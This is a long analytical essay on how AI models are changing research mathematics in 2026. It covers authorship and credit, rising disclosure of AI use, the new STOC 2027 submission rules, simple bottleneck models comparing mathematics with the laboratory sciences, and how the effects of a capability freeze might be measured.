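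The announcement started a debate about who deserved the credit. In a statement quoted in *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026), Buckmaster called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", referring to the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Credit is harder to assign in mathematics than in chess. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa supplied a strategy, Alpöge and Buckmaster developed it, and AI models did part of the work. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, for a fluid with no outside force.

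Nobody has settled how to record such contributions. OpenAI signs papers as a company, Anthropic lists Claude as an author, and thousands of mathematicians have signed a declaration that reserves authorship for people, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* blog. These rules affect who does the work. If most of the credit goes to whoever runs the final computation, a mathematician has less reason to publish a promising strategy that a company could carry out first.

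Access is just as uneven. Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann proof both came from internal models, and Baker estimates that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for its Navier–Stokes solution. Few universities could pay for that much computing, even if the companies let them use the models. Until this changes, the companies choose which great problems to work on and whether to look for an explanation of a proof before moving on.

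A capability freeze could narrow this gap if companies released the models they already have. At the slower of the two rates Roodman and Bye found, the cost of a computation that is $3 million today would fall to about $640,000 after one year and $29,000 after three. An ordinary research grant could then cover it, so people who want to understand the answer could choose the problem.

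## How widely mathematicians use AI: disclosures, surveys and the STOC 2027 submissions

Most mathematicians use public models, usually for tasks much smaller than solving a major open problem. Interest grew after July 2025, when several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians who had dismissed AI as too error-prone then began experimenting with it.

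### Papers that disclose AI use

The share of mathematics papers that disclose AI use rose steeply during 2026.

| Period | Papers counted | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mathematics preprints on arXiv | 4% |
| August 2026 | Mathematics preprints on arXiv | 25% |
| 14–18 September 2026 | 152 arXiv papers in two fields | 40% |
| Late November 2026 | New mathematics papers | About half |

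The April and August figures come from Epoch AI's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami, 2026), which also found that 6% of preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. The November figure is from Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). These counts cover different papers and may define AI use differently, so they don't form a single time series.

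The September count is the most detailed. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026), De Bie, a professor at Ghent University, describes opening every new paper in classical analysis and representation theory for a week. Authors reported using AI for the mathematics in 53 papers (35%), and only for language, typesetting or figures in another eight (5%). In six papers (4%), they stated that they had used no AI. The other 85 (56%) contained no statement about AI use.

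If no author of those 85 papers used AI for the mathematics, the true share was 35%. If their authors used AI as often as those who wrote a statement (53 out of 67), the share was 79%. The 79% figure is probably too high, since authors who used AI have more reason to write a statement. De Bie thinks the 35% figure is probably too low.

Disclosure can also rise when use doesn't. For each of the 152 papers, De Bie wrote to the authors to request a disclosure statement or a comment on the existing one, and several promised to add one. Some of the increase since April may therefore come from mathematicians reporting what they already did. Saad and Ting found that astronomers disclosed very little of their AI use in 2025. Developers also released stronger models between April and August, so the increase doesn't show how quickly adoption would grow if the models stayed the same.

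Mathematicians are also posting more papers, according to Contaldi's arXiv counts. Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* reports that AI-written papers are inundating the editorial boards of many journals.

### What mathematicians use AI for

Interviews give a better idea of what mathematicians do with AI than counts of disclosures. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on a reporter's interviews with more than 20 mathematicians at their main international congress in July 2026. The sample was not representative, but a fair number said that AI had helped their research in limited ways. De Bie's correspondence and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), by the Stanford mathematician Liu, give more examples.

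| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| Searching the literature | Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis, asks AI which results he needs from an unfamiliar area. Before, he might have read a 500-page textbook that turned out not to apply. |
| Connecting results | One author told De Bie that AI had found a link between their thesis and another of their papers. |
| Building examples | ChatGPT constructed a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that change by fixed rules) with special properties that Alonso Castillo-Ramirez needed. |
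| Computation | Geordie Williamson runs quick experiments with AlphaEvolve. |
| Proving lemmas and filling gaps | Neckrasov chooses an approach, tells OpenAI's agent Codex which papers to read, and has it work out the details. |
| Checking drafts | Neckrasov has Codex review his papers. |
| Formalisation | Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, put GPT-5.2 Pro's proofs of several Erdős problems into Lean. |
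| Writing | Liu used AI to make tables and figures, correct grammar and rephrase sentences. |

The most common use of AI the reporter heard about was searching the literature. Avigad said people feel less threatened by a powerful search engine than by a system that proves theorems. Even Neckrasov, the heaviest user in the interviews, has a picture of the whole project before he asks for a proof. He wants AI to help him "process my own ideas faster, rather than replace my own ideas".

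Mathematicians may still have a lot to learn about using the models they have. Liu describes OSVerify, a free system for checking proofs in which one AI agent looks for errors and another judges whether they are real. Three leading AI systems, one of them running GPT-6 Astra, had found nothing wrong with a proof in number theory after 12 rounds of review. OSVerify found an error in it using an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Liu presents OSVerify as one of his own group's systems and chose this example, so it doesn't show how often the system does better. But it shows that a different procedure can matter more than a newer model, and gains of this kind would still be possible if AI capabilities were frozen.

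### Why some mathematicians don't use AI

Some mathematicians reject AI on principle. Liu mentions an August 2026 essay by M. Weinreich that argues for total opposition to AI in mathematics, and the Association for Human Mathematics, founded the next month to protect mathematics as a human endeavour.

The dispute became public when students at the California Institute of Technology planned a "Mathathon", in which 100 teams would use AI to attack open problems for 40 hours. Critics warned in an open letter that AI companies would take credit for students' work and that the event would produce a flood of poor mathematics. According to one of the organisers, about 2,000 mathematicians signed the letter and another 2,000 people applied to take part or judge. Quanta Magazine reports that after talks between the two sides, the organisers changed the goal to finding new proofs of old results. Many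 of the critics evidently objected more to the students' plans for AI than to AI itself.

Others worry about losing control of their ideas. Liu describes mathematicians who tell nobody about an idea until the work is finished, because another person or an AI system might use it first. When OpenAI announced ten results in August, researchers in the field said key ideas might have come from their unpublished work. A mathematician with this worry has a good reason not to type a half-finished argument into a company's chatbot.

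Cost keeps some people from using AI, though a subscription is cheap compared with most research expenses. Neckrasov pays $200 a month, or $2,400 a year, which is a lot for a graduate student without a grant. The United States has roughly 8,000 academic research mathematicians, according to *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026). Subscriptions for all of them at that price would cost about $19 million a year, a small sum for a national science budget. In October the Simons Foundation started a $15 million effort to give mathematicians access to AI tools and pay for workshops on standards for evaluating AI. Torres (2026), in *No. 031*, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI are contributing money and tools to the effort, so they are helping to fund standards for their own products.

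AI companies' internal models aren't available through any subscription. De Bie recommends that authors always disclose financial support from these companies and early access to their models, because readers otherwise can't tell whether an ordinary user could have obtained the same result.

### STOC 2027

Theoretical computer scientists prove theorems about what computers can do and how efficiently, and they usually announce their best results at conferences. STOC, the Symposium on Theory of Computing, is one of the two leading conferences. It received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. Submissions for the 2027 conference closed on 2 November 2026, and STOC's public list shows 1,665 papers.

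The programme committee had expected a rise. In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, it predicted 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules. AI, it wrote, had made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. The committee feared that it would have too many papers to discuss properly, that more of them would be mediocre, and that speakers would be unable to answer basic questions about their own work. It adopted these rules as an experiment:

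- Nobody may be an author on more than five submissions.
- Authors give their names, and all of them must be human.
- Every submission is public.
- An author records a video explaining the paper.
- Authors and reviewers may use language models but must disclose how.

The video should last 20 to 30 minutes and show at least one author presenting. AI may help with the slides but not give the talk. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject even a technically strong paper for a poor talk.

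This rule makes authors, rather than reviewers, show that somebody has understood the proof. At three reviews per paper, each member of a 99-person committee would have to write or delegate about 50 reviews for 1,665 papers, up from 24 for 800. A bad talk gives reviewers a quick reason to reject a paper, but a good talk is weaker evidence of understanding, because an author could rehearse a script that a model wrote and nobody asks questions during a recording.

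AI probably explains much of the increase, but the total doesn't show how much. STOC submissions had been flat for two years, so ordinary growth is unlikely to explain a doubling. Submissions also rose by 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS, two other theory conferences with earlier deadlines. If STOC had grown at those rates, it would have received about 1,200 to 1,330 papers, which accounts for roughly half of the extra 865. The rest could reflect newer models and wider use of AI by November, or something particular to STOC.

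Most of the new rules should have kept the number of submissions down, but the open permission to use language models may have encouraged some people to submit. One author appears on five papers in a row near the top of the list, the maximum allowed, though a productive theorist could write that many without AI. Some papers on the list may have dropped out since, because STOC treated a paper as withdrawn if its authors missed the video deadline of 16 November.

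AI could raise submissions by helping established theorists finish more papers, by helping newcomers enter the field, or by prompting people who worry about being overtaken by an AI user to submit sooner. Earlier submission would raise the total for a year or two without adding research in the long run. The submissions are public and must disclose substantive AI use, so someone could count how many authors are new to the field and how many relied on AI. The committee's decisions, due on 1 February 2027, will give a first indication of how many of the extra papers are good.

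### Credit, journals and hiring

The Leiden Declaration, which reserves authorship for people, is the broadest attempt so far to set rules for AI in mathematics. It grew out of a meeting of around 60 researchers and policymakers in the Netherlands in autumn 2025. It asks mathematicians to disclose AI use and take responsibility for anything they publish under their names. It also calls for peer review of every paper and for measures to make conditions more equal for universities and companies, according to Scientific American. Gizmodo's *A new declaration warns AI could threaten the foundations of mathematics* quotes Rodrigo Ochigame as saying that disclosure may be the easiest part to put into practice.

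Publishers have begun to require authors to disclose AI use. De Bie reports that Springer will make AI statements compulsory for all new submissions by the end of 2026. According to The Aperiodical, an author who posts unchecked AI output on arXiv faces a one-year ban, and after that arXiv will post the author's papers only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them.

Mathematicians disagree about what a disclosure statement should contain. De Bie wants authors to name the model and say which theorem or section it helped with, but some of the authors he contacted refused to name it. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) says a statement should normally describe what a tool did and leave out the product's name. If AI capability stayed fixed, the names would be more useful to later readers, who could try the same model on the same problem as long as its developer kept it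 available.

Opinions also differ on who can be an author. The Association for Computing Machinery, which sponsors STOC, accepts only identifiable humans and doesn't let a group sign collectively, according to Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, so neither "OpenAI" nor "Claude" could sign a STOC paper. As a compromise, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) suggests allowing a company to be an author when it uses an internal model, but treating the model as an ordinary tool once the public can use it.

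Guo would go further and credit human authors only for what standard AI tools can't reproduce, even if they did everything by hand. That might be the choice of problem, a decisive observation or a new concept. This standard is hard to apply while models keep improving, because a lemma that earned credit in March may earn none by September. A freeze in AI capability would remove that difficulty. Referees would still have to find out what AI can reproduce, and a model that has seen the finished paper may make its ideas look easier than they were.

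Hiring committees have a similar problem, since a long publication list is weaker evidence of ability when papers are easy to produce. Fortnow (2026) reports in *How Will We Judge?* that a group of theory faculty has urged committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. This would reward careful work over volume, but it would favour people with a long record from before that date, because a student who began research in autumn 2026 could never present more than three papers.

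Mathematicians' institutions are already changing in response to models that anyone can use. In early December, theorists were also surveying their colleagues about how FOCS, the other leading theory conference, should change. Understanding AI's reporter had argued in early August that if AI progress stopped then, the basic structure of mathematics would stay the same, with people concentrating on new ideas and leaving more of the routine work to AI. The prediction about how they would divide the work may still be right.

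These institutions learn slowly. Speakers at STOC will present their papers in June 2027, seven months after the deadline, and the committee can try new rules only once a year. Because it changed five rules at once, it won't be able to tell from the first results which ones worked. If AI capability stayed fixed, the next few committees would face roughly the same models each year and could change one rule at a time.

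## Where mathematics follows the laboratory sciences and where it departs from them

After 2021, biologists could get a good prediction of almost any protein's shape for free. In 2026, mathematicians found that they could get many proofs for a few dollars. In both fields, one stage of research became cheap while the stages around it changed much less, so it helps to compare the two fields stage by stage.

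| Stage | Field | What AI speeds up | What limits the pace | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Laboratory sciences | Spotting promising candidates | Funding, data and equipment | Decide which problems matter |
| | Mathematics | Trying examples and finding patterns | Judging which questions are worth asking | Pose most of the questions |
| Finding an answer | Laboratory sciences | Prediction, design and data analysis | Preparing samples and running experiments | Handle materials and exceptions |
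| | Mathematics | Proofs, counterexamples and literature searches | Problems beyond the model's reach | Choose approaches and guide long projects |
| Checking | Laboratory sciences | Catching failed measurements | Repeating experiments | Judge whether the data support the claim |
| | Mathematics | Writing and checking formal proofs | Referees' time when there is no formal proof | Confirm that the formal statement is the right one |
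| Writing up | Laboratory sciences | Drafting and correcting English | Editors' and reviewers' time | Take responsibility for the claims |
| | Mathematics | Drafting and typesetting | Weak exposition | Bring out the main idea |
| Digestion and use | Laboratory sciences | Suggesting follow-up work | Further experiments and, for drugs, clinical trials | Test and apply the result |
| | Mathematics | Shortening and explaining proofs | Readers' time and the lack of credit | Generalise, teach and reuse |

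### What the fields have in common

AI first made candidate answers easy to produce. DeepMind predicted more than 200 million protein structures within a year, and OpenAI's internal model wrote the 722 papers in the October release. People then had much more to check. In a November talk, *The Future of Mathematics*, Avigad (2026) says that AI-generated content is overwhelming arXiv and the journals.

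Traditional refereeing works poorly on AI-written mathematics. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, explain that referees don't check every line of a long paper and rely partly on what mathematicians might call its smell. An author without the right intuition usually makes superficial mistakes as well as serious ones, so an expert becomes suspicious well before finding the fatal one. AI-written mathematics can look flawless and still contain a basic error. Editors in other sciences have a similar problem, because they can no longer treat polished prose as a sign of careful work.

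Tao concludes that the amount of AI a field can use before the output becomes slop is "roughly proportionate to how stringent your verification is" (The Decoder, *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math*). By that rule, mathematicians with a proof assistant can use much more AI than a laboratory that has to repeat each experiment.

Individuals also gain before their field does. AlphaFold 2's users deposited more structures than other researchers, while the total number deposited hardly changed. The total number of mathematics papers, by contrast, has already risen sharply, but a paper mainly benefits its author until somebody else uses it. A mathematician who gets a lemma from AI in an afternoon saves a week of work immediately, while other people may take years to find the lemma, trust it and build on it.

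### What makes mathematics different

In *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) gives three reasons why mathematics suits AI so well: mathematicians agree on what counts as a correct proof, proofs can be produced and tested without physical experiments, and much of the literature is available digitally. AI companies therefore worked on mathematical problem-solving before many other uses. A developer can let a model attempt thousands of proofs and reward those a checker accepts, which is much harder to do with experiments on living cells.

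Exact checking still can't detect that a formal statement differs from the intended theorem. Klowden and Tao point out that if someone formalised Fermat's Last Theorem with a definition of "natural number" that includes 0, the equation 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ would refute the formal statement.

Mathematicians had moved a little towards the natural sciences before language models arrived. When proofs such as that of the four-colour theorem relied on long computer calculations, mathematicians learned to ask for code that others could run and extra data to test it against. Klowden and Tao expect them to borrow more from the sciences, including statistical evidence and speculative theory. They think such borrowing will be safer than in the past because proofs will be easier to obtain when somebody needs certainty.

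The fields differ most in what people want from a result. A drug that works is valuable to patients even if nobody knows exactly why, but mathematicians gain much less from an unreadable proof of something they already believed. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis argues that such proofs add little to mathematics even when they are correct, because people can't build on them.

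### How one slow stage limits the rest

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research as a set of tasks that all have to be done. AI may perform some of them extremely well, but the others still hold back the whole. A simple version of this idea is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much faster a system runs when some of its parts speed up:

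overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (sum over all stages of share of time ÷ speed-up of that stage)

Suppose a mathematical project used to need 100 days of work. The figures are only an illustration, because nobody has measured how mathematicians divide their time between the stages of a project.

| Stage | Days before AI | Speed-up | Days with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a proof | 50 | 20× | 2.5 |
| Verification | 15 | 10× | 1.5 |
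| Writing | 15 | 3× | 5 |
| Digestion | 20 | None | 20 |
| **Total** | **100** | **3.4×** | **29** |

The project goes about 3.4 times as fast, even though AI finds the proof 20 times as fast. Digestion's share of the total time rises from a fifth to more than two-thirds. Even if the other stages took no time, digestion would still take 20 days, so the project could never go more than five times as fast.

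AI speeds up laboratory science less than it speeds up mathematics. Suppose a laboratory project takes 100 days, 60 of them spent on experiments that AI can't shorten. If AI makes the rest of the work ten times as fast, the project takes 60 + 4 = 64 days, a speed-up of about 1.6. Even if the rest took no time at all, the speed-up would be less than 1.7.

A stronger model would shorten the project less than faster digestion would. If AI found proofs 40 times as fast instead of 20, the project would still take almost 28 days, whereas halving the time for digestion would cut it to 19. During a capability freeze, mathematicians could therefore gain more from better explanations and libraries than they would lose by not getting a model that finds proofs faster. But the formula does not cover problems that only a stronger model could solve.

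The speed-up also depends on whether digestion counts as part of the job. If the job is only to produce a verified and written proof, the work fell from 80 days to nine, almost a ninefold speed-up. Some of the disagreement about how much AI has changed mathematics comes from this choice.

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep working on the same mix of tasks. In Jones's model, a research group can move its budget to the tasks that are slowing it down. If machines account for a third of its spending and become infinitely productive, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 1.5. Jones gets 2.25 because the group can spend the freed third on its remaining tasks.

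If the shares of time above are also shares of spending, Jones's formula gives a speed-up of about 5.0 for the mathematician and 1.9 for the laboratory. With unlimited improvement in everything except digestion in mathematics and experiments in the laboratory, the limits are 25 and 2.8. The limit for mathematics is 25 because removing the other four-fifths of the work makes the project five times as fast, and putting five times as many resources into digestion makes it five times as fast again.

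The limit of 25 is optimistic for mathematics. It assumes that someone who used to prove theorems can become equally useful at explaining other people's, and that five people can digest a proof five times as fast as one. Jones cites estimates of the strength of bottlenecks in hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and these are typically close to the value used here. But they come from differences between the people on research teams, and machines may not affect research in the same way.

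### When proofs arrive faster than people can digest them

While a single project can wait for its slowest stage, a whole field keeps producing results. If mathematicians and their models produce 100 proofs a month and people digest 20, the queue grows by 80 a month. After a year, 960 proofs are waiting, and one joining the queue then will wait four years. After three years, the wait is 12 years. At 20 a month, people would need three years just for the papers in OpenAI's October release. *Why are we even doing all this?*, a satirical post by the particle physicist Rikab Gambhir (2026), calls that release a list of "700 highly obscure barely-readable facts".

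Readers can pick the 20 proofs that look most useful and leave the rest in an archive. Bessis expects formal mathematics to split this way into a library that people understand and a second one, which he calls "Mathslop", of results that are certainly true but that nobody has understood. The second library would still be useful to anyone who only needs to know whether a statement is true. But someone has to choose what goes into the first, and that also takes some reading.

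A queue can also grow because a few items take a very long time. *Queue & AI* (2026) describes this in software development, where AI shortens the average task but makes very slow tasks more common. Suppose proofs reach a referee at random times, one every five days on average.

| | Time to check each proof | Average checking time | Average wait before checking starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | Always 4 days | 4 days | 8 days |
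| With AI | 1 day for nine in ten, 21 days for the tenth | 3 days | About 11 days |

The referee works faster on average, but authors wait longer because any paper that arrives during the 21 days spent on one difficult proof must wait until the referee finishes it. A journal could reduce the delay by sending very long proofs to a separate group of referees or requiring that such proofs be formalized.

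### Will mathematicians work in larger teams?

Tao expects mathematics to become more like the laboratory sciences in how people divide the work. Until now, he says, a mathematician has had to frame the problem, plan an approach, carry it out, check it and write it up. Lean lets a group divide a proof among its members, as in the magma project, and AI can supply skills the group lacks. Klowden and Tao imagine some mathematicians specialising in getting proofs from AI under a senior colleague's direction, while others read the new results and propose what to study next. Baker expects a laboratory style of work only for mathematicians who manage AI systems.

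Etingof and Gerovitch propose a laboratory led by a faculty member, in which students with a shared background would work as follows:

1. The group meets to discuss a problem, and students take notes.
2. The faculty member asks an AI system to respond to the notes.
3. Students study and check different parts of the response, and the group discusses it.
4. They write the ideas that survive into a shared document, which they keep revising with comments from one another, the faculty member and AI.

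They would judge the laboratory both by its mathematics and by how much its members learned. The second measure matters because a model could produce many theorems for a group without teaching anyone in it to judge them.

Similar groups already exist, though they study AI as well as mathematics. The University of Washington Math AI Lab has 61 students on 14 projects this autumn, an average of just over four per project. Groups at Math+AI @ Cornell typically have three to six people, from undergraduates to professors. Both organisations are large by the standards of pure mathematics, but their teams are small.

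Larger teams would need new rules for credit. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), written after 32 mathematicians met in October, suggests listing who did each task, such as analysis, validation and writing, as laboratory scientists do. If a paper doesn't separate these roles, its authors should collectively understand it in detail. Liu points out that three groups contribute to the understanding of an AI-assisted proof: the people who built the tool, those who used it to solve the problem, and those who explain the solution. The first two groups now compete for most of the credit.

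There is good evidence against the forecast of larger teams. In the natural sciences, teams that used AI were smaller than other teams, and single-author papers rose sharply in several fields in 2026. If an AI system can search the literature, run the computations and write the Lean code, a mathematician may not need a specialist for each task.

Large collaborations seem most likely where the work consists of many separate pieces and people want to share the product, as with a formal library or the magma project. Developing a new theory is harder to divide, since nobody knows at the start what the pieces will be.

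A second objection is about training. *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that a mathematician's ability to choose questions and direct research differs from the ability to manage people or machines and depends on technical skill. Senior mathematicians can supervise AI well because they spent years proving things themselves. A student who joins a laboratory as a supervisor of AI may never get that practice. The proposal by Etingof and Gerovitch partly answers this objection by having students discuss the problem before it goes to the AI and check the response afterwards.

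### Will mathematicians remain necessary?

In the interviews that Epoch AI published before 2025, the Fields medalist Richard Borcherds predicted that people and AI would work together for only "a short phase", after which AI would be so good that "human intervention just makes it worse". He guessed that AI would overtake people at research in about ten years. Strong chess players had once told him that computers would soon stop improving because they didn't understand the game, but the computers kept improving.

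In the same interviews, Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do research unassisted within three or four years. AI did so for some problems in less than two, since most results in OpenAI's October release came from a single prompt. Scott Aaronson, who published Braverman's essay on his blog, now refers to a "post-superhuman-theorem-prover world". In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, the computer scientist Amit Sahai (2026) says that the AI systems he has worked with already produce beautiful new ideas. He expects all mathematicians to learn how it feels to be unable to keep up.

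Jones's model helps explain why this could happen in mathematics before it happens in biology. Suppose again that machines account for a third of research spending and become infinitely productive. If they also took over a quarter of the tasks that people now do, progress could at most quadruple. If they took over 90% of those tasks, it could be up to 225 times as fast. Jones names pure mathematics as a field where thinking is nearly all of the work, so AI could in principle reach the higher share there, whereas in drug development it would also have to run the experiments.

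But Borcherds's argument depends on AI continuing to improve, and a capability freeze would stop that. Chess players stopped being useful partners to engines because the engines became stronger every year. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes an economic model by Davidson and colleagues in which progress can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks, if automation advances fast enough. During a freeze, automation could advance only through better scaffolds and more computing.

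People still do much of the work with the models available in December 2026. Tao notes that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved even after massive spending on computing. Alpöge supplied the starting ideas for the Riemann proof and guided Claude for months. If AI capability were frozen at this level, the period of joint work between mathematicians and AI, which Borcherds expected to be short, could last as long as the freeze. It would already be over for many routine lemmas, where a mathematician's help may only slow the model down.

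### What stays the same if people choose the questions

Braverman and Bessis think producing theorems was never the most important part of mathematics. Most true statements have no direct use and interest nobody. Braverman argues that a theorem matters because people decide it does, and that they can legitimately change their minds. If someone discovered alchemy and the price of gold collapsed within hours, he writes, nobody would accuse appraisers of cheating. An AI system can suggest questions and help evaluate them, but in his view it can't decide what matters to people.

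Bessis considers a theorem from one of his unpublished papers his second best, yet it was easy to state and prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and inventing the language to state it. He then made his reputation by using one of those definitions to settle a well-known conjecture. AI can now settle a conjecture without producing a new concept like this one, but he thinks the concept is worth as much as before.

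In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, Brune and van Erven (2026) add a practical reason for people to choose which questions get funded. Mathematics is infinite, so no computing budget can cover all of it.

This argument is a stronger defence of the purpose of mathematics than of mathematicians' daily work. In the example above, finding a proof took up half of the time before AI and less than a tenth afterwards. That is a large change in the profession, even if its aims stay the same. Bessis accepts this and expects that doing mathematics without AI will become unthinkable. He worries that students and money will leave before mathematicians have explained what else they do.

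He was also too cautious in his forecasts about proofs. Writing in the spring of 2026, he imagined an AI company announcing a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis a year later, though he didn't expect exactly that. The real proof came within months and was almost nine times as long. He described the aftermath more accurately, since mathematicians did have to explain why a correct proof wasn't enough.

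People choose the questions in biology too, but a biologist studying a disease can measure success by whether patients recover, which doesn't depend on what other biologists admire. Pure mathematicians have fewer outside measures. They used the difficulty of a theorem as a substitute, and now need another. Grant Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit that new proofs have had. The Harvard report recommends giving less credit for the first proof of a result when AI can supply the argument with little work.

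### Slow institutions and a shrinking supply of problems

Even if no better model appeared, universities and journals might take decades to adapt to the existing ones. The economic historian Paul David made a similar case about electricity in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took about two more decades to reach half. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work.

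Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this reasoning to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades because people and organisations change slowly, however quickly the models improve.

Mathematicians have so far mostly used AI for tasks that fit the way they already worked, such as searching for papers, proving lemmas and checking drafts, so these uses spread within months. Crystallographers took up AlphaFold 2 just as quickly because their software already accepted templates. Changing how the field is organised takes longer. A student who starts a five-year doctorate under new rules in autumn 2027 will finish in 2032, and a department will need several such cohorts to learn whether the rules work.

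The comparison with electricity is imperfect because motors and power stations kept getting better and cheaper during those decades. Some of the later gains came from better technology, but under a capability freeze, AI could get cheaper but not better. Mathematicians also have no factories to rebuild, so twenty years is probably too long for most of their changes.

Depletion has the opposite effect. If a frozen model can solve only some of the known problems, most of its new results will come early, perhaps before institutions have changed at all. To compare the two effects, suppose that the model can solve 6,400 open problems and that users find half of the remaining solutions each year. Suppose also that mathematicians digest 500 results in the first year, and that this number rises by 100 each year as more of them turn to this work.

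| Year | New solutions | Results digested | Waiting at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,200 | 500 | 2,700 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 600 | 3,700 |
| 3 | 800 | 700 | 3,800 |
| 4 | 400 | 800 | 3,400 |
| 5 | 200 | 900 | 2,700 |
| 6 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| 7 | 50 | 1,100 | 750 |
| 8 | 25 | 775 | 0 |

By the end of year three, users have found seven-eighths of the solutions, but mathematicians have digested only 1,800 of them. Digestion peaks in year seven, when new solutions have almost stopped. Announcements would therefore run out long before mathematics stopped changing. The dates depend on the invented numbers, but the order holds whenever people find solutions much faster than they digest them.

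Some of the waiting results may never be digested, because explaining a solved problem earns so little credit. Bessis once announced a theorem as a remark on the last slide of a talk and never wrote out the proof. He had hoped a younger mathematician would write it, but now thinks that by claiming the result he removed anyone's reason to do so.

How soon a frozen model runs out of new results also depends on how many can be reached by connecting published ideas that nobody has yet put together. Bessis calls this supply the "Overhang". He expects it to be gigantic, because a mathematician may read only a few hundred papers in a career, out of millions. A model that has learned from most of the literature is well placed to find these connections.

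New problems don't necessarily add to this supply. Baker says that if AI solved the problems in his notebooks, he could easily think of harder ones. Those would keep mathematicians busy, but a frozen model might not be able to solve them. Bessis thinks the Overhang grows when solving a problem introduces new concepts and questions, as happened with Erdős problem 1196. If people leave most AI-written proofs undigested, a frozen model will run out of problems sooner.

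## What evidence would show that a fixed level of AI is enough

Nobody has yet seen what mathematicians do with the same AI for several years. Between January and November 2026, a mathematician who always used OpenAI's best public model moved from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra, with at least four versions in between. If she proved more in November than in January, the reason could be a better model or ten months of practice. Very little controlled evidence shows how much people gain from practice.

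### Three claims and their thresholds

People who say that today's AI is enough to change mathematics may mean different things. The weakest claim is that most papers will use it. A stronger claim is that mathematicians will understand more results than before, and the strongest is that they will reorganise how they do research. Each claim needs a threshold set in advance, because almost any outcome can look like a change afterwards.

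| Claim | What to measure | Possible threshold | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most papers use AI | A random sample of new papers, with questions to the authors | AI helped with the mathematics itself in more than half | About half disclose some use; De Bie found 35% for the mathematics in two fields in September |
| Mathematicians understand more | Results that people outside the original team have explained or used within five years | 25% more per mathematician than the earlier trend | Too early to measure |
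| Mathematicians reorganise research | Team size, statements of who did what, and rules for doctorates | Team size shifts by a quarter, half of joint papers list roles, and half of doctoral programmes change their thesis rules | New conference rules and hiring advice |

Mathematicians have nearly reached the threshold for use with existing models. But they could all use AI to look up references without adding any more to mathematical knowledge than before.

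The threshold for understanding has to be well above ordinary growth. Litt told Epoch AI that tools such as better literature search probably raise productivity by no more than a percent or two. Even if they added 2% every year, output would rise by only about 10% in five years, so a 25% rise would be hard to explain as ordinary growth. The threshold for reorganisation counts a change in team size in either direction, since there is evidence for both larger and smaller teams.

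### Running an old model on new problems

One test is to keep a copy of a model and give it new problems every year, using the best scaffold available by then. The newest model gets the same problems. Suppose the results in 2029 looked like this:

| Model | Scaffold | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2026 | 40% |
| 2026 | 2029 | 55% |
| 2029 | 2029 | 80% |

The old model gained 15 points from three years of better scaffolds and prompts, and replacing it added another 25. If the old model's gain kept growing each year, that would support the claim that a fixed model is enough. But if the gain stopped growing after a year while newer models kept scoring higher, users would have little left to learn about using the old one.

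*Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes MathArena, the testing platform that comes closest to such a test. It normally adds new questions from recent mathematics papers each month, and it retires them after three months. The best model of May 2025, o4-mini, has an estimated score of 17.6% on the current questions, compared with 80.6% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The choice of scaffold made little difference to the scores.

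This suggests that most of the progress on such questions comes from better models rather than better use of them. But the models work without a user who asks follow-up questions or suggests an approach, so the user's skill can make little difference. The scaffolds were also the companies' standard coding tools, so the results are little evidence of what experts could achieve by tuning a scaffold to an old model.

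The main confound is that the problems can get harder or easier. On MathArena's short-answer questions, GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell from 96.5% in August to 90.4% in October, and the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 64.9% to 45.7%, probably because the questions got harder. Testers should therefore run the old model on the same questions with both its original scaffold and the newest one.

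They would also need many questions. MathArena's August set had 57, few enough that chance alone could shift the difference between two scores near 50% by about 18 points either way. Measuring the difference to within five points would take nearly 800 questions, or somewhat fewer if both versions answer the same ones. *LemmaBench* (Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat, 2026) could supply these, because its software turns lemmas from new papers into self-contained problems. The best model tested proved 40.8% of them on its first attempt.

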